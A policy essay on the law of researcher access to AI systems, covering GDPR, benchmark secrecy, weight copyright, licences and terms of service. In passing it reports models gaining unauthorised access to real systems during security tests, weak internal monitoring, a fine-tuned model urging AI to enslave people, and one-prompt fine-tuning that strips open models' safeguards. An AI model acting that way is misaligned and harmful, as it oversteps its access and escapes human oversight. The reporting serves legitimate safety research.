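The order undermines any claim that user conversations can never safely leave the company. It gives weaker support for publishing them, because sharing them with a few lawyers and experts whom a judge can punish is much safer than putting them on the internet. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names. New York Times reporters soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches, and people tell chatbots much more than they typed into AOL.

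### What European law lets researchers do

Consent is a difficult legal basis for safety research on chats under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Researchers must obtain it before they use the data, and the chats already exist by the time a safety question comes up, so someone would have to go back to the users. A team that receives de-identified chats has no contact details for them. The company could ask its users, but those whose conversations went worst might be the least likely to reply. Many chats also describe a patient, a colleague or a former partner who never had an account.

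Researchers can often use personal data without consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how in *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, a draft published for consultation in April 2026. A private body can rely on legitimate interest if it shows that its purpose is legitimate, that it needs the data, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The EDPB says that genuine research often carries significant weight in that balance, even if it is commercial. A public university would normally rely instead on a law that gives it the task of doing research.

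The law also presumes that research is compatible with the data's original purpose. A developer that gives chats to a university therefore does not have to show that its users signed up with safety research in mind, but both the developer and the university still need a legal basis.

The EDPB uses six factors to decide what counts as research, including sound method, ethical standards, results that others can check, and the researchers' freedom to choose their questions and publish their answers. One of its examples is a start-up that joins a university to study bias in generative AI, passes an ethics review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. An independent safety team should qualify more easily here than under Article 3 of the copyright directive, because the EDPB considers how people work and does not require a particular kind of organisation. All this flexibility depends on safeguards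 for the people in the data, according to the EDPB's factsheet *Scientific research* (2026).

Sensitive data are much harder to use. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, including information that someone could infer from a text, and a legitimate interest is not enough to use it. The team needs explicit consent, data that people have plainly chosen to make public, or an EU or national law that permits the research. For private chats, a team without consent therefore depends on national law. German law, for example, allows such research if the interest in doing it considerably outweighs the interests of the people concerned. These rules are a real obstacle for a team studying how a chatbot treats suicidal users, because it can hardly leave out information about their health.

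These rules do not create an anticommons, even though a set of chats may involve millions of people. Each person may object or ask the team to delete their data, but the team can sometimes refuse, for instance if deletion would seriously impair the research. If someone withdraws, the project loses one record but can continue. Only the developer can block access to the whole set, because the GDPR allows it to share chats for research but does not require it to.

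### What anonymisation can do

The GDPR does not apply to data from which nobody could reasonably identify a person. A table counting how many chats about pathogens ended in a refusal can usually meet that standard, but twenty million chats without names may not, as the AOL case suggests. In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice accepted that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. The ruling helps with survey answers, but chats are harder because their text can name the author. The EDPB (2026) announced in April that it had created a team to speed up its guidelines on anonymisation.

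Heavier anonymisation also removes information that some researchers need. A team studying why a chatbot encouraged a delusion needs the exact words of the conversation, including the details that identify the user. Replacing every name in a training corpus would break the word-for-word matches that OLMoTrace relies on.

A company's own use of its chats can help show whether privacy is its real reason for refusing to share them. OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. In 2025, its economists and a Harvard professor published a study of how people use ChatGPT, using software to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic without any researcher reading them. OpenAI could run a safety team's classifier in the same way and return only the totals, so privacy would be a good reason to withhold the raw text but a poor reason to withhold the totals. If a company allows this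 kind of analysis for research on homework but not on self-harm, it is probably more worried about the results than about its users' privacy.

### Personal data in corpora and models

The training corpus is also full of personal data, most of it from people who have never dealt with the developer. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training on such data, case by case. People's reasonable expectations matter, and even the author of a public page may not have expected this use. Measures such as excluding certain sites or letting people opt out in advance can tip the balance towards allowing the training. The opinion does not cover sensitive data, which a corpus scraped from the web inevitably contains. The 2026 draft on research partly fills that gap by explaining when researchers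 may treat a social media post as plainly made public by its author. They have to check each poster's choice and the platform's settings, which is realistic for a few hundred posts but not for a web-scale corpus.

Regulators also have to decide whether the weights contain personal data. According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify people from the model or extract their data by querying it, using any means reasonably likely to be used. The developer must be able to show this, and the opinion mentions resistance to known extraction attacks as relevant evidence.

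The best way to find out whether a model has memorised people's addresses is to try to extract them, but a safety research team that succeeds has collected personal data. The team needs a legal basis for collecting it, and should delete or disguise the addresses before publishing. The research provisions in data protection law suit this work fairly well, and the results would help a regulator judge a developer's claim that its model is anonymous. A developer that makes this claim has a weak case for citing data protection to keep such researchers out, because they will find no personal data if the claim is true.

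The opinion also lets regulators order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model if milder measures are not enough. Researchers who had spent years working with that model could then be unable to repeat their work, as happened to users of Books3 when the file disappeared.

### Secret test questions

Test writers have reason to keep their questions secret. Once the questions are on the web, a developer may train on them by accident, and this contamination is hard to detect from outside.

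An outsider without the training corpus can estimate how much of a published test leaked into it by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. Suppose the model can answer a share *a* of such questions without having seen them, a share *c* of the published test leaked, and the model gets every leaked question right. Its score on the published test is then *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*, so *c* = (*p* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). If it scores 70% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones, about a quarter of the old ones leaked.

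That estimate is uncertain. With 200 questions in each set, chance alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 5% to 45%. If the new questions happen to be ten points harder, that would explain the whole gap in scores without any leak. Models also don't memorise every question they see, so a leak can be larger than the gap suggests. When Scale AI wrote roughly a thousand new school-level arithmetic problems to match a popular public set, some models scored up to eight points lower on the new ones, while the leading models barely dropped. That could mean that the leading models had not seen the public problems, or that they had but were good enough at arithmetic to do as well on new ones. Researchers would need the training corpus to find out which.

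Some test writers add a canary, a long random string, to every file so that developers can find the test and remove it from training data. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data contained the string but not necessarily the test, because people quote well-known canaries in blog posts about contamination. The statistical methods that Zarzecki and colleagues tried are also unreliable.

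Keeping test questions secret avoids these problems only while they stay secret. Anyone who runs a secret test through a company's API sends the questions to the company's servers. The company may promise not to keep them, but the test writers usually cannot check whether it has kept them.

### Who saw FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch kept nearly all of them secret to prevent contamination. The best models at the time solved about 2%. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25%, and at about the same time Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

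Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and one of Epoch's leaders said publicly that it should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose it. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

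Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. Any of three differences could explain the gap. OpenAI had released a different version of the model from the one it tested, and Epoch used a newer set of problems and probably less computing power. Better evidence comes from problems that Epoch withheld from OpenAI. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems in the hardest tier and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI owned. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it owned, the opposite result would be more likely. However, the sets are small, and the withheld problems may have been easier.

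Epoch kept the questions secret, which protected the measurement from every developer except OpenAI, the one it was most important to exclude. OpenAI had the questions because it owned them, while its rivals and critics could not inspect them.

A test writer who only wants to protect the measurement should be willing to show the questions to a neutral inspector, publish them once the test is out of date, and name anyone who has seen them. An owner who wants an advantage over competitors has reason to refuse all three. Questions in tests of dangerous biology may help someone build a weapon, so they remain unsafe to publish even after the test is out of date. The group behind such a test can still say which developers have had a copy.

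The university team can also ask the group that wrote the safety test to run its unpublished questions on the model and report only the scores. If the group refused even this, it would probably have a reason other than protecting the test.

### What a company leaves out of its risk report

Developers' own records are the hardest evaluation data to get. They include failed tests, incident reports, and transcripts in which a model did something it should not have. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report*. The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions, partly because internal monitoring would probably limit the harm.

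METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, read the unredacted version. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

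Someone who read only the public report might have reached the same conclusion for a worse reason. The reason matters because a more capable model may also be safe if good monitoring keeps the risk low, but the next release could be unsafe if the risk is low only because the current model's abilities are limited.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is good evidence that the company was not simply suppressing criticism. But the review was fairly light and based only on the internal report, so METR could not see anything Anthropic had left out of it.

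Anthropic withheld far more from a second METR project, which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, explains that METR nevertheless had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

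Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Both statements were accurate, but only the private one showed how close the company was to a factor of two.

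### Is confidentiality the real reason?

Competition explains some of these redactions better than others. Estimates of algorithmic progress would interest a rival, so the heavy redaction in the second project fits Anthropic's stated reason. Redactions mattered much less in an earlier METR pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which studied the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. If companies mainly hid embarrassing findings, redactions should have mattered more in that pilot.

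Examples of weak monitoring are less obviously useful to a competitor, but there are still respectable reasons to withhold them. An attacker could use them, and a later model might be trained on published examples and learn what the monitors miss. Test writers hide questions for a similar reason, and the same checks apply. Anthropic could publish each example once it had fixed the weakness, or let an outsider review them all and confirm that each was dangerous to publish. If it did neither long after the fix, embarrassment or fear of lawsuits would better explain why it was withholding them.

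Another sign is whether the withheld material tends to be unfavorable to the company. In the monitoring case it made the company look worse, and in the research case it indicated that the company was closer to its threshold. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and both come from a developer that let an outsider see its records. Outsiders can't find this kind of evidence at companies that show their records to nobody.

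Sharing records can also help the company correct its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident when it did if it had not been gathering material for METR.

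Giving one trusted reviewer access does not help everyone else as much. In March, METR (2026) likewise saw five passages that the public had not seen when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that others cannot inspect. Accountants can check confidential books because their profession agrees on what the books should show, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers therefore need to debate the evidence in public before anyone can audit against a standard. On this view, even giving METR staff-like access does not solve the main problem, because the university team cannot tell whether METR interpreted the withheld examples correctly.

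## Ownership and secrecy of model weights

A developer can serve millions of customers without giving any of them a copy of its model's weights. While it keeps the weights to itself, it hardly matters whether it legally owns them. Ownership starts to matter once the weights leave the company through a release, a leak or a theft. By then, people whose work went into the training data may also have claims on the weights.

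### Can a developer hold copyright in weights?

US copyright law protects only works with a human author, and it is doubtful that weights have one. A training program starts with weights set to random numbers, has the model predict the next word of a text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Engineers choose the model's design, the data and the settings, but nobody chooses the individual weights. In 2024 the US Copyright Office said it was unsettled whether copyright covers weights.

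Copyright protects compiled software, which is also a file of machine-produced numbers, because it preserves the expression of the programmer who wrote the source code. If weights preserve any human expression, most of it probably belongs to the people who wrote the training data rather than to the developer. The European database right doesn't fit weights well either, because it covers collections of independent items that people can look up separately, and a single weight means nothing without the others. British law may give developers more protection, since it covers some computer-generated works that have no human author.

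Companies have claimed copyright in weights anyway. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Someone posted the weights online about a week later, and in March Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice against a program that helped people download them. The dispute produced no ruling on whether Meta had a copyright to enforce.

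If copyright does not cover model weights, their licence is only a contract, so a researcher who gets the file from someone else does not need the developer's permission to copy it.

### What trade secrecy covers

Developers of closed models therefore rely mainly on trade secrecy. The international standard is Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) examines in detail. The weights of a leading closed model should easily meet the standard's requirements of secrecy, commercial value and reasonable precautions. They are valuable because a rival with a copy could offer the same model without paying to train it, and developers protect them by limiting which employees and computers can access them.

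A company does not have to register a trade secret. Katyal and colleagues point out that companies decide for themselves what counts as one, and nobody tests the claim unless it goes to court. This criticism is fair for vague claims over "algorithms" or "data", but a court would probably uphold a claim over the weights.

Trade secret law forbids theft, bribery and breach of a confidentiality agreement, as well as using or passing on information known to have come from such acts. It allows independent discovery. Kilic notes that TRIPS places this protection within the law of unfair competition and avoids calling the information property. American law has moved towards treating trade secrets as intellectual property, while the European Union does not recognise them as an exclusive right.

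Trade secret law generally doesn't forbid working out a secret from the product itself. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending carefully chosen queries to the company's API. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. But one layer is a small part of a model, and nobody has a comparable way to recover all the weights of a large one.

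A company can show researchers its model weights under a confidentiality agreement without losing trade secret protection. Trade secret law therefore explains why researchers have to sign an agreement, but not why they get no access at all. A company still has reason to limit how many people see the weights, since a public leak can end the secrecy permanently.

The EU's trade secrets directive has exceptions for whistleblowing and for protecting certain legitimate interests. Kilic wants clearer public-interest exceptions, like those that limit other intellectual property rights. Such exceptions mostly help someone who already has the information, such as an employee who finds that a company has hidden a dangerous test result. The university team has no information to disclose until the company gives it access.

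A developer that publishes its weights gives up trade secret protection for them, because anyone can then obtain them legitimately by downloading the file. The developer can still keep other information secret, as Mistral did with its training data.

### Song lyrics inside ChatGPT

In November 2025, a German court and an English court each considered whether a model can be an unlawful copy of the works used to train it. If it can, authors and publishers may have some control over weights that the developer has made freely available.

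In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models contain patterns learned from all their training data, not copies of particular texts. The court ruled largely in GEMA's favour, and Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) translates the main passages of the ruling. The court found it sufficient that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model", and that they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It did not consider it necessary to settle how memorisation works.

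The court also refused to apply Germany's general text-and-data-mining exception. It accepted that the exception covers copying for analysis, but the model had kept the lyrics themselves as well as information about them. The case did not concern university research, but the same reasoning could rule out the research exception, which also covers only mining.

According to the judgment, OpenAI warned that it would have to close its German business if the court banned the copies inside its models (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026). The case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court and could go on to the EU Court of Justice.

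In July 2026 the same Munich court applied its reasoning to Suno, an American company whose models generate music. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that keeping the models on German servers was itself an infringement, because the models had memorised the songs. Under the order in LG München I (2026), Suno can be fined up to €250,000 each time it breaks the ban on storing those songs in a model in Germany.

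GEMA proved memorisation by giving Suno the songs' titles, their full lyrics and a broad description of the genre. TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno* objects that hardly anyone uses the product this way, and argues that courts should be suspicious of prompts designed to produce a copy. Safety researchers routinely write such prompts to learn what a model can be made to do. A team that extracts a memorised chapter from a model on its own computers has good evidence about memorisation, but on the Munich court's view it has also shown that those computers hold an unlawful copy.

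### Getty's photographs

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. During the trial, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because the training had not taken place in Britain. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids people to import or deal in commercially if they know or have reason to believe that it is one.

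In the judgment published by the National Archives, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be an intangible file. But she held that the file must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. The weights took up 3.44 gigabytes, while the LAION-5B dataset came to about 220 terabytes when downloaded. That is less than one byte of weights for each of the dataset's 5.85 billion images, so the model could not have stored them all.

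Stable Diffusion could still have stored a few of its training images. The expert witnesses agreed that it sometimes produces near-identical copies of them, especially those that appear many times in the data. Getty did not claim that this had happened to any of its photographs. Taylor Wessing concludes that the English and Munich courts reached different results mainly because of what was proved in each case, which seems right. If Getty had extracted one of its own photographs from the weights, the English judge's test might have led her to the same answer as the Munich court.

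Getty's appeal could have wider effects than the Munich ruling. Getty argued that a model is an infringing copy if its developer made unlawful copies while producing it, even if none of them remains in the weights. The judge rejected this argument but let Getty appeal. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she called the point novel and important and said the appeal had a real prospect of success. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

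### Downloading and hosting a model

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model makes a copy of it and keeps another on the university's server. The legal risk depends on which view of weights prevails.

| View of the law | Who could object to the researcher's copy |
|---|---|
| A model that stores no copies is not an infringing copy (English High Court) | No one whose work was only used in training |
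| Memorised works are copies inside the model (Munich court) | Owners of works that the model memorised |
| A model is an infringing copy if its training involved unlawful copying (Getty's argument) | Potentially any owner whose work the developer copied unlawfully |

The High Court's view implies that British researchers can download a model trained abroad with little concern about copyright. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* draws the same conclusion for anyone importing a model that stores no copies of the relevant work.

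The Munich view could affect some of the models that safety researchers use most. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages (roughly three dozen words) at least half the time. A German university that hosts this model may therefore be keeping an unlawful copy of much of the book. It would have some defences, since German law lets researchers copy up to 75% of a work for their own non-commercial research, and all of a short work such as a song. But these limits are for people copying a known text, and no researcher can list everything a model has memorised.

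A German team could also run the model on a server abroad. This would avoid keeping the weights in Germany, but the team could still face claims over the answers it published. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the EU Court of Justice suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. That opinion concerns a company running a public service, and researchers can reduce their own risk by publishing short extracts.

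American law is less developed on whether model weights are copies of the works used in training. Taylor Wessing notes that the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* did not consider the question. He treated memorisation as evidence about market harm, and Meta's models had produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. In 2025 the Copyright Office suggested that weights can infringe when a model's output is substantially similar to a work it was trained on. A researcher could still plead fair use, with a much better case than a company selling the model.

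GEMA has so far sued large companies, so a university that studies a model in private is an unlikely target. A group that publishes modified weights so that others can repeat its work is at greater legal risk. The Munich court rejected GEMA's claim that offering a model communicates the songs to the public, but TechnoLlama reports that the court still barred Suno from offering its model in Germany insofar as it contains the songs.

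### Open-weight licences

Some open-weight models come with almost no conditions. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences that let people use, change and share the files for any purpose. Researchers mainly have to keep the copyright and licence notices when they share the files.

Meta's Llama licences are stricter. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' output to improve any language model outside the Llama family, so a team could not use Llama 2 to write training examples for a safety filter built on another company's model. Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 and instead required developers who use the output in this way to put "Llama" in the new model's name. Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. The licence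 also ends for anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property. If a university's publishing house brought such a case, the university's computer scientists could lose their right to use the model.

Some terms of use conflict with safety research. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits deliberately removing the model's safety measures, and Google's policy for its early Gemma models prohibits attempts to get around safety filters. Researchers have to try removing these safeguards to find out how easily someone could do it. Meta also withheld the licence for Llama 4 from people living in the European Union and companies based there. A researcher in Paris may not need the licence if weights have no copyright, but her university's lawyers may not want to rely on that argument.

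There seems to be no public case of a developer using such clauses to stop safety research, and researchers openly publish work that appears to break them. In February 2026, Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reported that they had removed the safeguards of 15 open-weight models, including Llama and Gemma models, by training each on a single request for a fake news article that could cause panic. After this training, the smaller gpt-oss model complied with 93% of the harmful requests in a standard test, up from 13%, although most of those requests had nothing to do with fake news. Microsoft's example may not reassure a small team, because Microsoft can afford a dispute with Meta more easily than a university can.

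In 2024, researchers asked the U.S. Copyright Office for permission to bypass technical locks on AI systems. The Office found that they had not shown any harm to work on open models. In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), it stressed that it rejected the request for lack of the required legal and factual support and was not judging the merits of the research. The finding reveals little about how licences affect research, because the request was about technical locks, which downloaded models seldom have.

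Open weights have also helped researchers explain behaviour first seen in a closed model. In January 2026 *Nature* published a study by Jan Betley and colleagues, who had used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. The service did not let them examine the model's internal activity. Other researchers reproduced the effect in open-weight models and found an accompanying pattern of internal activity. When they removed that pattern, much of the harmful behaviour disappeared.

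Atkinson, who is generally sceptical of claims for open AI, counts this kind of study among the real benefits of openness. He adds that open models make experiments more stable. A company can change or withdraw a model it hosts, but not a copy that researchers have downloaded.

### Do secrecy and licensing create an anticommons?

Katyal and colleagues argue that AI companies' trade secrecy will produce an anticommons. The companies train on public material but hide what they took, and websites respond by restricting access for everyone. As more owners demand payment, material that was once free to use comes to require many overlapping licences. Katyal and colleagues suggest a fair-use defence for trade secrets, requirements to record where data came from, and compulsory disclosure.

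Their account fits training data better than weights, which are not on their list of what companies keep secret. Even for data, secrecy is probably only part of the cause. Many news sites block Common Crawl even though it publishes what it collects, so some owners evidently object to the use of their pages even when the user is open about it. Secrecy may lead to more blocking, because owners who cannot find out who copied their pages have more reason to block everyone.

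Closed weights do not fit the theory at all, because the university team needs the consent of only one company. Neither a fair-use defence nor immunity from suit would make that company provide anything. Compulsory disclosure would help more, though forcing a company to publish its weights would go well beyond what most safety researchers need.

If the Munich court's view prevails, open weights could become an anticommons, because every owner of a memorised work could object to the same file. A team building a dataset can leave out the work of an author who refuses, but it cannot reliably remove a memorised book from a finished model. Collective licensing would reduce the number of negotiations. The songwriters in the OpenAI case had given GEMA exclusive rights over the use of their lyrics in AI, so anyone who wanted to host a model containing those lyrics could ask GEMA alone. However, GEMA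 could not give permission for memorised novels or news articles.

### Why developers say no

Developers have good reasons not to hand out copies of their best models. Anyone who steals the weights gets a product that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and can use it without the company's safeguards or monitoring. In a 2024 study for the research institute RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways an attacker could steal weights, and recommended keeping few copies and limiting who can access them. A university department is an easier target than a large data centre, so keeping a copy there would add a real risk.

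Publishing weights carries a greater risk of misuse because nobody can recall them. Nobel and colleagues cite WormGPT, which criminals built on an open model to write malicious software and phishing emails. The Microsoft experiment showed that very little training can remove a model's refusals. Developers can partly protect open models by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on biological-threat material, but they could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

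Withholding model weights may delay misuse more than prevent it. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate that open models trailed closed ones by about three months on average. A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix the software flaws that a new model can find. Because the gap is short, safety researchers can often study an open model of similar ability fairly soon, though they cannot learn from it whether a particular company's safeguards work.

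Developers have both commercial and legal reasons to keep weights secret. Rivals could copy a model's design from its weights, and anyone with the weights can search them for memorised text far more thoroughly than a customer can. After the Munich ruling, a developer that gives outsiders the weights may help copyright owners prove their case.

These are mostly reasons not to hand over a copy of the weights, and they apply with less force to an experiment on the company's own computers. To learn whether a model that declines to discuss dangerous biology still has the knowledge, the university team could write the analysis code and let the developer run it. The team could agree not to search for copyrighted text, and the weights would never leave the company, so the risk of theft would be a poor explanation for a refusal. The developer would still have to commit staff time, check that the results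 revealed nothing secret and accept that they might be embarrassing.

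## Terms of service and technical locks on deployed models

Researchers who cannot get a model's weights can still test it through a customer account, for example by asking a chat model about dangerous biology. To open an account, they must accept the developer's terms of service, which usually include a usage policy. These policies typically forbid requests for help with weapons and attempts to get around the model's safeguards, but a safety test may consist almost entirely of such requests and attempts.

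### How companies respond to unwelcome tests

Companies have mostly responded by closing accounts. By early 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had done so most often. They withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many suspensions there were or what the researchers had done.

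The best-documented case involves one of their co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, who reported that Midjourney's image generator produced close copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees, but he opened new accounts and finished the work. MasterKey, a 2024 study of chatbots' safeguards, left Baidu's Ernie out of its main tests, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. A ban is especially disruptive for a laboratory that uses the same account for its other research.

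A company could also sue for breach of contract, but no AI developer is publicly known to have done this to a safety researcher. The company would struggle to recover much money, because answering a few thousand questions costs little and most of the damage to the company comes from what the researcher publishes. X tried to recover that kind of loss in 2023, when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over data the group had collected for reports on hate speech, claiming tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but by then the group had spent eight months defending itself.

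The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, is more frightening than terms of service alone because it carries prison sentences as well as civil claims. It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The law is poorly suited to ordinary safety tests. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a site's terms would not be a crime under the Act, in a case about researchers who planned to use fake accounts to test job websites for discrimination. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people do not break the Act by misusing information they are entitled to obtain, but it left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

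The legal risk is probably higher for a researcher who returns after a ban. In 2016 a US appeals court ruled that a company had acted without authorisation by collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and formally told it to stop. Anyone suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000. A modest set of test questions would hardly cause such a loss, though the cost of investigating them might count.

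No AI developer is known to have sued a safety researcher under the CFAA either. OpenAI came closest in February 2024, when it accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to get evidence for the newspaper's copyright suit. OpenAI made the accusation in arguing to dismiss part of that suit and did not bring a hacking claim of its own.

Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. HackerOne (2025), a company that runs programs rewarding outsiders for reporting software flaws, objects that the policy does not explicitly cover AI tests for harms other than security flaws. According to its *Public Policy* page, HackerOne asked the Department in April 2024 to fill this gap. The university team could argue that a chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous has a security flaw. It would be harder to argue this about a chatbot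 that gives women worse financial advice. The policy also binds only prosecutors, so a company could still sue.

Claims under section 1201, which bans bypassing technical locks, appear to be the rarest against researchers, but the penalties can be large. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of 10,000 test prompts counted as a separate act, the minimum would be $2 million. That would be an extreme reading, but a university lawyer might reasonably worry about it even if a lawsuit is very unlikely.

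In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group under both laws, alleging that it had used customers' stolen access keys to get into the Azure OpenAI service and produce harmful images despite the safeguards. The stolen keys make this case very different from a test on a researcher's own account, but the suit shows that a large company was willing to bring both claims when someone got past its safeguards.

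### What the developers' policies allowed

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024: the four that had suspended researchers, plus Google, Meta and Cohere. They found that only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation for enforcing a policy. They found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, so a researcher banned by one of the other four might have had no way to appeal.

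Several of the developers had promised not to take legal action against people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Those promises generally did not cover tests that made a model produce hate speech, misinformation or other forbidden content. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the review, though the reviewers still found its scope unclear.

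Companies revise their terms often. By 2025 the largest developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each decided which tests of their own models were acceptable, and they differed mainly in how a researcher could get permission. Anthropic's usage policy banned deliberate attempts to get around its restrictions and produce harmful output, unless Anthropic had authorised them beforehand. Google's policy allowed exceptions for purposes such as education and science if Google judged that the public benefit outweighed the harm. OpenAI's general terms banned bypassing its safeguards, so a researcher had to rely on its separate promise about safety research.

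The problem evidently persisted into 2026. In January, CyberScoop reported that HackerOne was trying to build a framework for companies to protect good-faith AI research the way they already protected security research.

### The request for an exemption

The 2024 round of exemptions from section 1201 is the best test of whether the law or the companies were blocking this research. Jonathan Weiss, an individual petitioner, asked for permission to bypass locks on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, wanted the exemption to cover other harmful output too. *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a joint letter from the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, asked for an exemption covering research on trustworthiness in general, "not limited to security or safety".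 Shayne Longpre and Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the 2024 policy review, represented the academics.

The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of the research, and HackerOne counts the Department as a supporter of the exemption. The opponents included an association of app developers and organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that the exemption would cover any disc player with AI in it. A lawyer for a coalition of copyright owners made a better objection at the hearing. He said that if fear of breaking a service's terms was stopping projects, an exemption would not help, because the Copyright Office could not protect anyone from a contract claim.

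The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, largely agreed with him. She considered only hosted services, because the supporters had shown no harm to work on open models. This exposed a flaw in their draft exemption, which covered only tests on a device that the researcher had lawfully acquired, or on a system whose owner or operator had authorised the test. The draft would not have helped researchers testing a hosted chatbot, because those with the company's permission would not need an exemption and those without it would not qualify.

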